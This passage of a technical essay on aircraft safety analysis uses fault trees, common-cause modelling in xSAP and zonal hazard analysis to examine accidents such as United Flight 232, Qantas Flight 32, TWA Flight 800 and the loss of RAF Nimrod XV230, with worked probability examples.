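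If a computer receives data from several sources and nobody has specified how they are related, the software also makes the risky assumption that any one of them is enough to keep the computer working. If the computer actually needs both airspeed and altitude, the tree will have an AND gate where it should have an OR gate, and the calculated chance of losing the function will be much too low. For wrong data, the software makes the more cautious assumption that an error from any source will cause an error in the output.

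Liu's software lists the equipment that shares a hazardous area but does not add the shared danger to the fault tree as a new event. Another program, xSAP, can add it. The user can define a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine, and list the faults it would trigger, either together or one after another within set times (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015, *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*). The program then generates fault trees that include the common cause and calculates the probability of the top event.

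In xSAP, an engineer could enter a fire in the shared room as a common cause that disables both pumps. She could do the same for the jets of hot air that engineers in Shanghai modelled, with each jet disabling the equipment in its path.

Bittner and colleagues report that Boeing evaluated xSAP on an industrial-size case study, which is some evidence that it can handle realistic systems. They do not say whether it revealed any hazards that Boeing's engineers had missed. xSAP treats all faults as independent except those that the user has linked to a common cause. If nobody enters the fire in the shared room as a common cause, xSAP will calculate the chance of losing both pumps as 10^-4.

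## What does the record of civil aviation show?

Accident investigators have found cases in which one event disabled systems that were supposed to be independent. In 1989, debris from one engine of a DC-10 airliner disabled three separate hydraulic systems. In 2010, debris from one engine of an Airbus A380 cut both the main and the backup wiring for some systems. The FAA also concluded, after a series of fuel tank explosions, that engineers were unlikely to find everything that might ignite the vapour in a tank.

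These cases are a biased sample because investigators write reports about hazards that analysts missed, not about hazards that analysts found and designers removed. The cases can show how an analysis went wrong, but not how often zonal analysis or causal enumeration succeeds. They also do not directly test zonal safety analysis (ZSA). Engineers designed the DC-10 more than 20 years before ARP 4761 set out the method, the A380 case tested a particular risk analysis, and the fuel tank case tested a search for causes.

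### Three hydraulic systems near one engine

United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 19 July 1989 when the fan disc in its tail engine broke apart. The fan disc is the heavy wheel that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. The flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The DC-10's pilots needed hydraulic power to move the control surfaces, so they could steer only by changing the thrust of the two engines on the wings. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes later, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

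The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes how Douglas, the DC-10's manufacturer, had dealt with this danger. In January 1970, the FAA set a special condition for the DC-10 because the existing rule on engine failures was inadequate for the new aircraft. The condition required the design to minimise hazardous damage if a spinning engine part broke up. Douglas replied in July that it had isolated and arranged the engines and their systems so that the chance of a failure in one harming the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later.

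Douglas had separated the three hydraulic systems so that they did not share fluid and each had alternative sources of power. But all three had parts close enough to the tail engine to be damaged if it failed. The pumps for system 2 sat on the engine itself, directly below the fan, and parts of that system broke away when the fan came apart. The pipes for systems 1 and 3 ran through the right half of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and fragments cut both. The NTSB found titanium on the broken ends of the pipes. The fan contained titanium, but no part of the surrounding airframe did.

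As with the three identical channels discussed earlier, an analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the separate systems would have left out the one event that could disable them all. Making each system more reliable would hardly have reduced that risk.

Douglas, the FAA and United considered a total loss of hydraulic power so unlikely that they gave pilots no procedure for it. After the accident, investigators asked DC-10 pilots to fly a simulation of the damaged aircraft. A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, and the pilots found it virtually impossible to control speed, direction and touchdown point at the same time. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped.

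A zonal inspector could have seen that the pipes were near the engine, but to recognise the hazard she would also have needed to know how far the fragments might spread and how hard they would hit. The FAA did not publish guidance on this until March 1988, although an internal order of 1975 contained much of the same information. The NTSB thought that Douglas could have taken more precautions if somebody had predicted where the fragments would go. It also said that, in retrospect, the danger should have received more attention from Douglas and in the certification requirements. An inspector therefore needs a list of what each component can do to its neighbours as much as she needs access to the zone.

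### A valve in the third system

Douglas's remedy was to add a valve to the supply pipe of system 3, just ahead of the horizontal stabiliser. It closes automatically when the fluid in the system's reservoir drops below a set level. A second valve in the return pipe stops fluid from flowing back towards the break. If something cuts the pipes in the tail, system 3 keeps enough fluid for the pilots to work some of the control surfaces on the wings, and they can still adjust the stabiliser at half its normal speed. The FAA ordered airlines to fit both valves to every DC-10 by July 1991.

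The valve is a barrier that works whatever caused the leak, but not wherever the leak is. If the pipe breaks upstream of the valve, closing the valve will not save the fluid that the wing controls need, so Douglas had to know the layout to choose where to put it.

Another possible remedy was to add more hydraulic systems. The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in having more than the three or four already fitted to large airliners. It reviewed three earlier accidents to aircraft with four systems:

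- In 1971, a Boeing 747 hit a lighting structure while taking off from San Francisco and lost three systems.
- In 1981, a bearing failed in the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011. The fan escaped and disabled three systems.
- In 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead gave way on a Boeing 747 in Japan. The sudden loss of cabin pressure damaged all four systems, and more than 500 people died.

The first two aircraft landed safely on the one hydraulic system they had left, so a fourth system can be useful. But the fourth system did not help in Japan, where one event disabled all four. The NTSB recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power, which would be less likely to fail for the same reason as the hydraulics.

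### Why engine discs break

The investigation also shows how hard it is to prevent an accident by removing its cause. The disc on Flight 232 had a small flaw that formed when its titanium was made. A crack started there early in the disc's life and grew over 15,503 flights. United's inspectors examined the disc six times and passed it every time. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was nearly half an inch long.

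The NTSB could not establish why the last inspector had missed the crack. He may not have prepared the disc properly, or he may not have turned it to see the part hidden by the cable it hung from. Loose powder from the inspection process may have covered the crack. He may have given that part of the disc only a quick look, because inspectors usually found cracks elsewhere. An FMEA could cover all these possibilities in a single row, "crack not detected", but each would still have to be dealt with separately.

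After the accident, the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of other discs that might have similar flaws. The largest group was 213 discs made by the same process. Airlines sent four of them back to the manufacturer for further examination, and two had real anomalies. Searching for this cause was therefore worthwhile, although it could not protect an aircraft from a disc that broke for another reason.

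There were plenty of other reasons. The NTSB listed some of the earlier failures in which large rotating parts broke up or escaped from an engine:

| Accident | Cause |
|---|---|
| DC-8, Rome, 1970 | Flaw in the titanium |
| L-1011, Atlantic City, 1972 | Unsuitable titanium alloy |
| L-1011, New York, 1981 | Failed thrust bearing |
| DC-10, Miami, 1981 | Object left inside the engine after maintenance |
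| Airbus A300, Yemen, 1982 | Metal fatigue |
| Boeing 747, Congo, 1985 | Loss of cooling air |

Preventing these failures would take very different kinds of work, but someone deciding where to put a hydraulic pipe only needs to know where the pieces could go.

The same report includes a rough measure of how aircraft cope once an engine has failed in this way. Between 1976 and 1983, engine makers and airlines recorded 203 relevant cases in which debris escaped from an engine. Fifty-two of these involved a broken disc, and 15 of those, fewer than a third, caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. These figures include the uneventful cases that a list of accidents leaves out, but they don't measure how much safety analysis helped, because in some cases the debris may simply have missed everything important.

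### What Airbus had to assume about the A380

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the inner left engine of Qantas Flight 32, four minutes after takeoff from Singapore with 469 people on board. *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident. When Airbus designed the A380, manufacturers had much better guidance on engine bursts than Douglas had in 1970.

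Accidents prompted most of that guidance. After the DC-10 accident at Miami in 1981, the NTSB asked the FAA to tell manufacturers how to comply with its rule on engine failures, and the FAA published guidance in 1988. After the Sioux City accident, the NTSB asked for a revision that accounted for where the fragments had gone. The FAA issued one in 1997, and Airbus used the European equivalent for the A380.

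Engine makers had to show that dangerous debris would escape no more than once in 10^8 hours of engine operation. The aircraft's designers could not use this figure as a reason to ignore the danger. They had to assume that a disc had burst and then work out the damage. First, they had to keep critical equipment out of the path of the debris where practicable. Otherwise, they could add shields or send duplicate wires by different routes. They then had to calculate the risk that remained, as follows:

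1. Take a fragment of a standard size, such as a third of the disc.
2. Plot the paths it could take within a set angle on either side of the disc's plane of rotation.
3. Work out which paths would lead to a catastrophe.
4. Show that these make up less than a specified fraction of the total.

The designers repeated this for other fragment sizes, but considered each size separately. In civil aviation, this is called a particular risk analysis. It resembles a zonal analysis because it depends on where things are, and it starts with the physical effect of a failure, whatever its cause.

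The aircraft's layout has to prevent most engine bursts from being catastrophic. If each of an aircraft's four engines burst once in 10^8 hours, the aircraft would have 4 × 10^-8 bursts per flight hour. The usual ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition is 10^-9 per hour, so no more than one burst in 40 could destroy the aircraft.

### More than one fragment

The disc on Flight 32 broke into three main pieces. One large fragment went through the front of the left wing, cut bundles of wires, passed through a fuel tank and came out of the top. Another cut a bundle of wires under the middle of the fuselage. Some of those wires were backups for the ones in the wing, so several systems lost both sets of wires.

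The ATSB concluded that the damage exceeded what the standard analysis allowed for, mainly because several fragments took different paths and hit wires that backed each other up. An analyst who traced one fragment at a time could find that no single path crossed both wiring routes and reasonably consider the routes separate.

Suppose that a large fragment has a 5% chance of cutting the main wires and a 5% chance of cutting the backups, but cannot hit both. If there is only one fragment, the chance of losing both sets is zero. If there are three fragments and each flies off independently, the chance that at least one hits each route is:

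1 − 2 × 0.95^3 + 0.90^3 = 0.014

That is about one burst in 70. The true figure could be higher or lower depending on the layout, because pieces of the same disc leave in related directions, not independently. It would be zero only if the layout prevented the pieces from reaching both routes in the same burst.

Inspectors who survey one zone at a time can miss a cross-zonal hazard in much the same way.

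The guidance treated some equipment as especially important, including the valves that cut off flammable fluids to a damaged engine and the fire extinguishers for the other engines. On Flight 32, the crew lost the use of the fuel shut-off valve and fire extinguishing system for the outer left engine, which had not burst. After landing, they could not turn that engine off while fuel leaked from the wing nearby. Firefighters stopped it about three hours later by pumping foam into its intake.

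The number of failures also initially prevented the landing-distance software from giving a result. The crew entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight. At that weight, the software applied a safety margin for each failure, so the calculated distance was longer than the runway. A 10% margin, for example, would more than double the distance if applied nine times in succession. The crew then entered the real weight, which was higher. For overweight landings the software applied the margin only once, and it now showed 100 metres to spare. Airbus later calculated that the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres on the 4,000-metre runway with maximum braking.

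### Why one aircraft landed and the other crashed

The most important difference between the two flights is that the A380's pilots could still move enough control surfaces to fly and land normally, while on the DC-10 the fragments had removed the only source of power for the controls. The ATSB found that the A380 remained capable of safe flight despite the damage, as the guidance intended.

This is some evidence that better guidance on burst engines led to a safer aircraft, but it is not strong, because the accidents differed in other ways. One engine was in the tail, close to the hydraulic pipes, and the other was on a wing. The pieces came from different parts of the engine and took different paths. The A380 also had five pilots on board, though the ATSB thought the usual crew would probably have handled the emergency similarly.

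The A380 was also lucky to avoid a lasting fuel fire. The fragment that went through the tank was hot enough to start a fire, and a brief flash fire did occur, but conditions in the tank could not sustain it.

### A pipe that was too thin

The turbine disc on Flight 32 burst because a small oil pipe inside the engine was faulty. Rolls-Royce had drilled a wider section at the end of the pipe slightly off centre, which left the wall too thin on one side. The pipe cracked and sprayed oil into a space hot enough to ignite it. The fire weakened the connection between the disc and its shaft until the disc came loose, sped up and burst.

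A list of failure causes is of limited use if the people making the parts do not know which entries concern them. The ATSB reviewed Rolls-Royce's FMEA for the engine and found that a failure of the pipe could lead to a hazardous engine failure. But Rolls-Royce had not classified the assembly containing the pipe as critical, so nobody told the factory staff to control its manufacture more strictly. Inspectors at the factory had also come to think it acceptable not to report defects they considered minor.

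In 2009, a Rolls-Royce engineer noticed that some of the pipes already in service could have thin walls. The engineer measured the nine assemblies then available in the factory and estimated that the largest likely error was 0.7 millimetres. Nine was too small a sample to represent the engines in service, but the form did not make this uncertainty clear. The engineers who reviewed it seem to have taken 0.7 millimetres as the maximum, and they allowed the engines to keep flying. The decision also required the approval of two senior managers, but nobody asked them for it.

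The engineers also misjudged what would happen if a disc came loose. Their models and their experience with related engines suggested that the engine would lose power before the disc could reach a dangerous speed, but the engine partly recovered and kept driving the disc.

Rolls-Royce found the engines with faulty pipes and either removed the affected parts or managed them in service. It also changed the engine's software to shut the engine down before a loose disc could spin too fast. The first change deals with one cause, but the second should help even if something other than an oil fire separates the disc from its shaft, provided the software detects the problem in time.

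The ATSB also recommended that the FAA and its European counterpart review the damage and add any lessons to their guidance. The accident was the first of its kind on the newest generation of large engines. An industry study cited by the ATSB had counted 58 earlier disc bursts between 1969 and 2006 in which debris escaped. Engines designed in the late 1960s accounted for 46 and those designed in the 1980s for 12. The 1980s designs may be less prone to these failures, but they had also been in service for fewer years, and the counts do not adjust for hours flown.

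### Looking for every source of ignition

On 17 July 1996, a Boeing 747 operating as TWA Flight 800 broke up soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators established that vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, but they could not be certain what had ignited it. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into the fuel gauge wiring.

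Before the accident, regulators and manufacturers assumed that the vapour in a fuel tank could burn at any time, so they put all their effort into keeping sparks and hot surfaces out of the tanks. Manufacturers tested components and analysed their failures to show that neither a single failure nor a probable combination of failures would ignite the fuel. The assumption was cautious, because the vapour from ordinary jet fuel is too thin to burn below about 38°C at sea level, although at 40,000 feet it can burn above about 7°C.

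The FAA's first response was to make this search more thorough. Its 2001 rule included Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88 (SFAR 88), which required manufacturers, and companies that had designed later modifications to the tanks, to review the fuel tank systems of existing aircraft for possible ignition sources. Both groups also had to write maintenance instructions to keep the tanks safe. For entirely new designs, manufacturers also had to limit the build-up of flammable vapour or make sure that an ignition would not be catastrophic.

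The search was slow to change airline maintenance. Operators originally had until December 2004 to adopt the new maintenance programmes, but the FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) extended the deadline to December 2008 to give them enough time to prepare.

### What the reviews missed

The manufacturers finished their SFAR 88 reviews, and more ignition sources then came to light. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes several that the reviews had not identified:

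- Lightning could make the fuel gauge probes in an Airbus A320 produce sparks.
- A badly fitted screw in an A320 fuel pump could fall into the electrical windings. The resulting spark could ignite vapour in the pump, and the flame could enter the tank through the hole left by the screw.
- Mechanics left the cover off a vent hole between the centre tank and the wheel well of a Boeing 777. The aircraft flew for more than 30 days before fuel spilled into the wheel well on take-off.
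- Protective sleeves on fuel pump wires wore out earlier than expected on Boeing 727s and 737s.

The Boeing 777 case involved a cross-zonal hazard. An aircraft's brakes can get hot enough to ignite fuel vapour, and they are in the wheel well when the wheels are up. The ignition source was working normally in a different zone from the tank, so a search for failures inside the tank could easily miss it. A zonal analyst would have a better chance of finding the hazard, because the ZSA procedure covers mistakes mechanics could make in each zone. The analyst would still have to think of a missing cover and then trace the route from the tank to the brakes.

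The sleeves show that a remedy can introduce a new cause of failure. Engineers had added them to prevent sparks between the wires and their metal conduits, and the FAA had ordered repeated inspections. In May 2006, a Boeing 727 with the sleeves was on the ground in Bangalore when a wing tank exploded. According to the FAA, early information indicated that the modification had caused premature wear and made the wiring unsafe.

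Even a new fuel pump designed to the strictest version of the rules developed an ignition source during a certification test. In 2008, the FAA learned that some operators had not properly carried out its order to protect wires near a hydraulic pump in the wheel wells of MD-80s, so some aircraft kept flying with a danger for which engineers had already specified a remedy.

The FAA concluded that it was "unlikely to identify and eradicate all possible sources of ignition". The examples support this conclusion, but they do not show that the reviews failed, because the FAA lists only some of the ignition sources that the reviews missed. To judge the reviews, one would also need to know how many sources they found and how dangerous those were.

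### Making the vapour harder to ignite

Investigators could describe the hazard of fuel-tank explosions well without knowing what had set them off. They had failed to identify the ignition source in three explosions: TWA 800, a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 in Manila in 1990, and a Thai Airways Boeing 737 in Bangkok in 2001. But the conditions were similar each time. The outside temperature was above 27°C, the aircraft was on the ground or had just taken off, and the tank was empty or nearly empty, with flammable vapour inside.

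The FAA also considered the 1989 bombing of an Avianca Boeing 727 over Colombia. The NTSB determined that the bomb punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, which destroyed the aircraft. The bomb's damage to the structure would not have been fatal by itself. An engineer studying pumps and wiring would have no reason to list a bomb as a hazard. The FAA judged that a system that made the vapour less flammable, or limited the effects of a fire in the tank, would have prevented all four explosions.

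The 2008 rule therefore required such protection on many existing airliners as well as new ones. Manufacturers could make the vapour less flammable, usually by reducing the oxygen in the tank, or limit the effect of an ignition, for example by filling the tank with a foam that keeps a flame from causing an explosion. The FAA set the required level of performance and let manufacturers choose the technology. It expected the rule to affect about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 new ones.

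Imaginary figures show why this can be more effective than looking for more ignition sources, and why it may still not be enough. Suppose that something capable of igniting vapour occurs in a tank once in 10 million flight hours, and that the vapour is flammable 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the rate of explosions is:

10^-7 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^-8 per flight hour

Reducing the flammable time to 3% would cut this to 3 × 10^-9. To get the same improvement by preventing ignition, engineers would have to eliminate 90% of the ignition sources, including the ones they did not know about. But 3 × 10^-9 is still three times the usual ceiling of 10^-9 for a catastrophic failure condition, so they would also need to eliminate two-thirds of the ignition sources.

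The calculation would be too optimistic if ignition sources tended to appear when the vapour was flammable. The protective system can also fail. The FAA set reliability standards for these systems, including requirements on undetected failures, and had to consider whether the equipment might itself create ignition sources.

Without further action, the FAA expected fuel tank explosions to destroy four more US-registered airliners over the next 35 years. It thought that preventing ignition and making the vapour less flammable would together avoid at least three of these losses. The new rule on flammability would prevent between one and two on its own, which implies that the measures against ignition would have to prevent at least one or two more. These are small numbers from a computer model, so the split between the two approaches is very uncertain.

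Cost also influenced the timing. The FAA acknowledged that the rule was expensive, and it acted only after several years of research had made the technology far cheaper than first expected. Until then, looking for ignition sources cost less, even though nobody could be sure of finding them all. The FAA estimated that losing one full Boeing 747 or Airbus A380 would cost society at least $1.2 billion.

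## Why did the Nimrod's zonal analysis fail, and what has defence learned since?

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230, a four-engined maritime patrol aircraft, in flight over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped and reached a hot air pipe near where the right wing joins the fuselage. Unlike the airliner accidents, this one is a fairly direct test of zonal hazard analysis (ZHA), because engineers had used the method on the Nimrod a few years earlier. The hazard log included an entry, H73, for a fire at that pipe.

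### Ninety seconds after refuelling

Defence Secretary Des Browne gave Parliament the timings of XV230's flight in a statement that appears in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). The aircraft took off at 09:13 GMT and later received 22,000 lb (about ten tonnes) of fuel from a Tristar tanker. At 11:11, about 90 seconds after the transfer, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings, including one of a fire in the bomb bay. They tried to reach Kandahar. FlightGlobal reports that they did not know at first how serious the fire was, because the aircraft had too little fire-detection equipment.

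The crew could not have put out the fire. It started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, according to *Zen and Safety Cases*, a 2017 speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the government's independent review.

An RAF board of inquiry investigated first. Its members could not visit the crash site because the area was too dangerous, so they relied on witnesses and on evidence from the troops who had first secured the site. They also had the accident data recorder and a badly damaged section of the mission tape, according to the *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230* (2025).

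The board could not be certain of the cause. According to a Ministry of Defence press release carried by Wired-Gov (2007), the most likely explanation was that fuel had ignited on a hot pipe in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that sits beside a fuel tank but is not meant to hold fuel. The fuel had probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation. A pressure-relief device in the main tank might have let fuel overflow during refuelling, or a coupling between two pipes might have leaked.

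Haddon-Cave agreed about the pipe. He thought the overflow was the more likely fuel source but did not rule out the coupling (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). New seals might fix a leaking coupling but not an overflow, and changing the refuelling procedure would not stop a coupling from leaking. Removing or covering the hot surface would have protected against fuel from either source.

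The Nimrod investigators were confident about the source of ignition but unsure about the fuel, whereas the investigators of TWA Flight 800 knew what had burned but not what had ignited it.

### Three design changes

Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed to the loss, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec.

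The Nimrod's original 1969 design included a cross-feed duct, which carried hot bleed air from a running engine to restart one that the crew had shut down in flight. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes the duct as running close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where escaped fuel could collect. In 1979, the MR2 added a supplementary cooling pack that drew hot air through ducting connected to the cross-feed, so the ducting was hot for much more of each flight. In 1989, refuelling in flight became a permanent capability, which created a new way for fuel to leave the tanks.

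Imaginary figures show how such changes multiply the risk. Suppose that in the original aircraft fuel reached the duct once in 10 million flying hours, and that the duct was hot only 2% of the time because crews used it only to restart engines. The rate of fires would be 10^-7 × 0.02, or 2 × 10^-9 per hour. If the cooling pack keeps the duct hot 80% of the time, the rate rises to 8 × 10^-8. If in-flight refuelling then makes fuel five times as likely to reach the duct, the rate becomes 4 × 10^-7. Each modification changes only one term, but together they make a fire 200 times as likely.

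An engineer who assessed only the refuelling equipment would have seen the fivefold increase. To see the rest, she would have needed to know what was in a compartment some distance away and how an earlier modification had changed that compartment's temperature.

The RAF confirmed to FlightGlobal that flight testing before 2006 had identified the risk of vented fuel reaching the hot pipe. According to Risktec, Haddon-Cave also found several previous incidents that should have served as a warning. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave said that the pipes were at 400 degrees and that people had come to treat fuel leaks as normal.

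### The entry for the dry bay

BAE Systems, the British company responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, shared the work, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took four years to produce.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise because the design was decades old. A survey by zone was a reasonable choice for such an aircraft, and Jones and Wilson later recommended one for mature aircraft whose design records are hard to find. The Nimrod team also chose the right places to look, since H73 was in the log.

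The problem lay in how BAE Systems and the project team handled the entry afterwards. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk level. H73 was in both groups, so they overlapped, and between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards lacked a conclusion, a risk level or both. Nobody can show that an aircraft's total risk is tolerable with that many gaps. The same source records that the project team nevertheless accepted H73 as "Tolerable".

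George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to Army Technology. He thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action. He also said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a fundamental design flaw. A BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004, two years before the accident.

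The same hazard was described as "Unclassified", "Tolerable" and "improbable". These descriptions are not very consistent, but none of them led anyone to put a barrier between the fuel and the pipe.

*The Nimrod Review*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers". This is true of the assessment but less true of the survey. Misjudging a hazard after finding it is a different mistake from never looking in the compartment, and a better checklist would not have prevented the misjudgement.

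### What went wrong in the analysis

Jones and Wilson went through Haddon-Cave's criticisms of the Nimrod's ZHA and turned each into advice for later teams. These are the lessons they drew, in their own interpretation:

| Stage | Advice |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Teach the team the technique and the worksheets, if necessary with a practice inspection |
| Survey | Record and photograph equipment as it really is, for example with torn insulation |
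| Survey | Look for harmful interactions with adjacent zones as well as inside each zone |
| Assessment | Get operating temperatures and similar facts from the design organisation, and check them with people who fly and maintain the aircraft |
| Assessment | Include maintenance experience in every probability |
| Assessment | Treat generic failure rates with extreme caution on an old aircraft |
| Assessment | Demand evidence for any claim that fire detection or suppression will help |
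| Afterwards | Use the results to create or update entries in the hazard log |

One reason to have the same people do the survey and the assessment is that a worksheet may describe the insulation as the drawings show it. An assessor who has never seen the aircraft would then have no reason to doubt that the pipe is covered, whereas someone who had looked into the bay might remember the gap in the insulation.

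Most of this advice concerns how analysts carry out zonal analysis. The method itself doesn't require them to ignore damaged insulation or borrow a failure rate from a newer aircraft. But small errors like these compound, because the analyst combines them in one calculation.

Suppose that an analyst estimates the risk of fire in a bay with four fuel couplings, next to a pipe that is always hot. She takes a generic leak rate of 10^-6 per hour for each coupling. She assumes that one leak in 100 will run towards the pipe, that the insulation has a 1% chance of being defective there, and that the fire protection will fail one time in ten. Her answer is:

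4 × 10^-6 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^-11 per flying hour

"Improbable" would be a fair description of that. Now suppose that she uses the fleet's own leak records instead. After the accident, the RAF required Nimrod crews to report every fuel leak, and a minister later said that they had reported more than 300 between November 2006 and July 2008, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*, an article by a law firm. If the fleet had flown 10,000 hours in that time and 1% of the leaks were in this bay, which are both guesses, the leak rate in the bay would be 3 × 10^-4 per hour. Suppose also that the insulation has a permanent gap and the bay has no fire suppression. The calculation becomes:

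3 × 10^-4 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 3 × 10^-6 per flying hour

The estimated risk is now 75,000 times higher, and three times the military target for losing an aircraft from all causes, although the analyst has used the same zone, accident sequence and arithmetic. The second estimate may be too high, since many of the reported leaks were probably small stains that could never have fed a fire. Even if only one in ten was large enough to matter, the risk would still be far above the first estimate.

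### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it sets only a loose upper limit on the rate of fires, just as a leak-free record sets only a loose limit on the leak rate of a single fuel union. If a fleet had flown 400,000 hours without a fire of this kind, the 95% upper limit would be about 7.5 × 10^-6 per hour, more than seven times the target rate for losing the aircraft from all causes.

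The Nimrod's record was even weaker as evidence because the aircraft had changed. Flights before 1979 provided no evidence about a duct that also supplied a cooling pack, and flights before 1989 provided little about overflows during refuelling. If only a quarter of the 400,000 hours came after the last of the three changes, the upper limit would be 3 × 10^-5. A fire can also become more likely over long service as seals harden and insulation wears.

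### Was the zonal method also at fault?

Poor execution does not fully explain why the zonal analysis failed. Overflow from the main tank, which Haddon-Cave considered the likeliest source of the fuel, would have been a cross-zonal hazard. The fuel would have left through the tank's relief outlet, run back along the outside of the aircraft and entered the dry bay. An inspector in the bay could have seen the couplings and the pipe, but no sign of the overflow unless it had left a stain, and at the relief outlet she would have seen nothing hot.

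Jones and Wilson's advice to treat the aircraft's outer surface as a separate zone is sensible. It would prompt analysts to ask where vented fuel goes. They would also need to consider what happens when a tanker transfers ten tonnes of fuel in flight, which they can't observe on an aircraft parked in a hangar. Filming the landing gear as it moves is much easier than reproducing an in-flight refuelling.

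Zonal analysis also does nothing to ensure that a team resolves the hazards it finds. A team can survey every compartment and fill in every worksheet while the important entries stay open. Hazard logs in general have this weakness, but it is worse when a survey produces a long list at once. If a team finds 100 hazards and leaves 40 unresolved, the one that will destroy the aircraft is hard to distinguish from the other 39.

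### Would a fault tree have done better?

An analyst who put "fire in the dry bay" at the top of a fault tree would have arrived at something like this:

Fire = (coupling leak or tank overflow) and hot pipe and exposed metal

If she believed that the insulation was sound, each minimal cut set would include an escape of fuel and a tear in the insulation, and the fire would appear to need two failures. If she knew about the gap, and that the pipe was hot in normal use, those two terms would always be true. The tree would shrink to:

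Fire = coupling leak or tank overflow

Either event alone would then be enough. That result is harder to overlook than a hazard log entry marked "Open", and under the civil standard it would rule out the design whatever the probabilities were.

But she could not have learned about the gap from the tree. She would have needed to inspect the aircraft or read very detailed drawings. She might also have left out the overflow. If the relief device opened because the tank pressure was too high, it was working correctly, and an FMEA row for a device that fails to open would not lead her to the overflow.

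Enumerating causes with the tree would also have required failure rates, and the evidence for those was just as poor. In chapter 13 of his review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave criticises the fleet's managers because nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures. Both are ways of studying causes without access to the compartment, and they might have revealed that leaks were common and that the hot ducts were deteriorating.

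A fault tree drawn by the same people under the same pressure would therefore probably have gone wrong too. It would have been most useful after the survey, as a small tree for H73 alone. An analyst can draw one in an afternoon, and would have had to state whether the metal was exposed, how often the pipe was hot and what would put out a fire. The safety case did not establish any of these properly.

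### The pressure on the project team

Haddon-Cave examined at length why nobody finished the work. In July 1998, an RAF review team had warned of low staffing, declining experience and falling morale in the Nimrod force. It described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and asked for management that was "highly attentive" to safety threats. Officials dismissed the warnings as "crew-room level, emotive comment".

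In the same year, the government began a large reform of defence. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which included the Nimrod team, then had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A programme to cut its staff by 20% to 40% began in 2002. The ministry also abolished several posts, bodies and procedures that might have caught a poor safety case, including the Chief Engineer of the RAF, the Inspectorate of Flight Safety and full airworthiness audits.

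Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for the aircraft. The RAF had planned to retire the MR2 in 2006, but its replacement, the MRA4, was late, so the MR2 was still flying when the RAF lost XV230 that year.

Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the cuts and reorganisations partly explained what Baber and a colleague had failed to do, but he did not accept them as an excuse. He called the organisational failings a significant causal factor in the loss.

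This is difficult to prove from one accident. A proper test would compare the Nimrod's safety case with those of other project teams that worked under the same cuts. The argument is persuasive mainly because the missing work was ordinary and needed no new technique. Closing H73 required somebody with enough time and authority to ask BAE Systems for the missing assessment and to refuse the safety case until it arrived.

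BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ were all blamed. QinetiQ's share matters particularly because, as the independent adviser, it was supposed to catch the other two's mistakes. Human Factors 101 adds that the ministry barely challenged the work it received.

### Turning off the hot air

After the accident, the RAF stopped using the hot air pipes that lay away from the engines and their fire extinguishers, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Nimrod Information*. The shutdown included the cooling pack and its supply. This removed the source of ignition without anyone having to establish where the fuel had come from. It was also much quicker than curing the leaks, as the 300 reports show.

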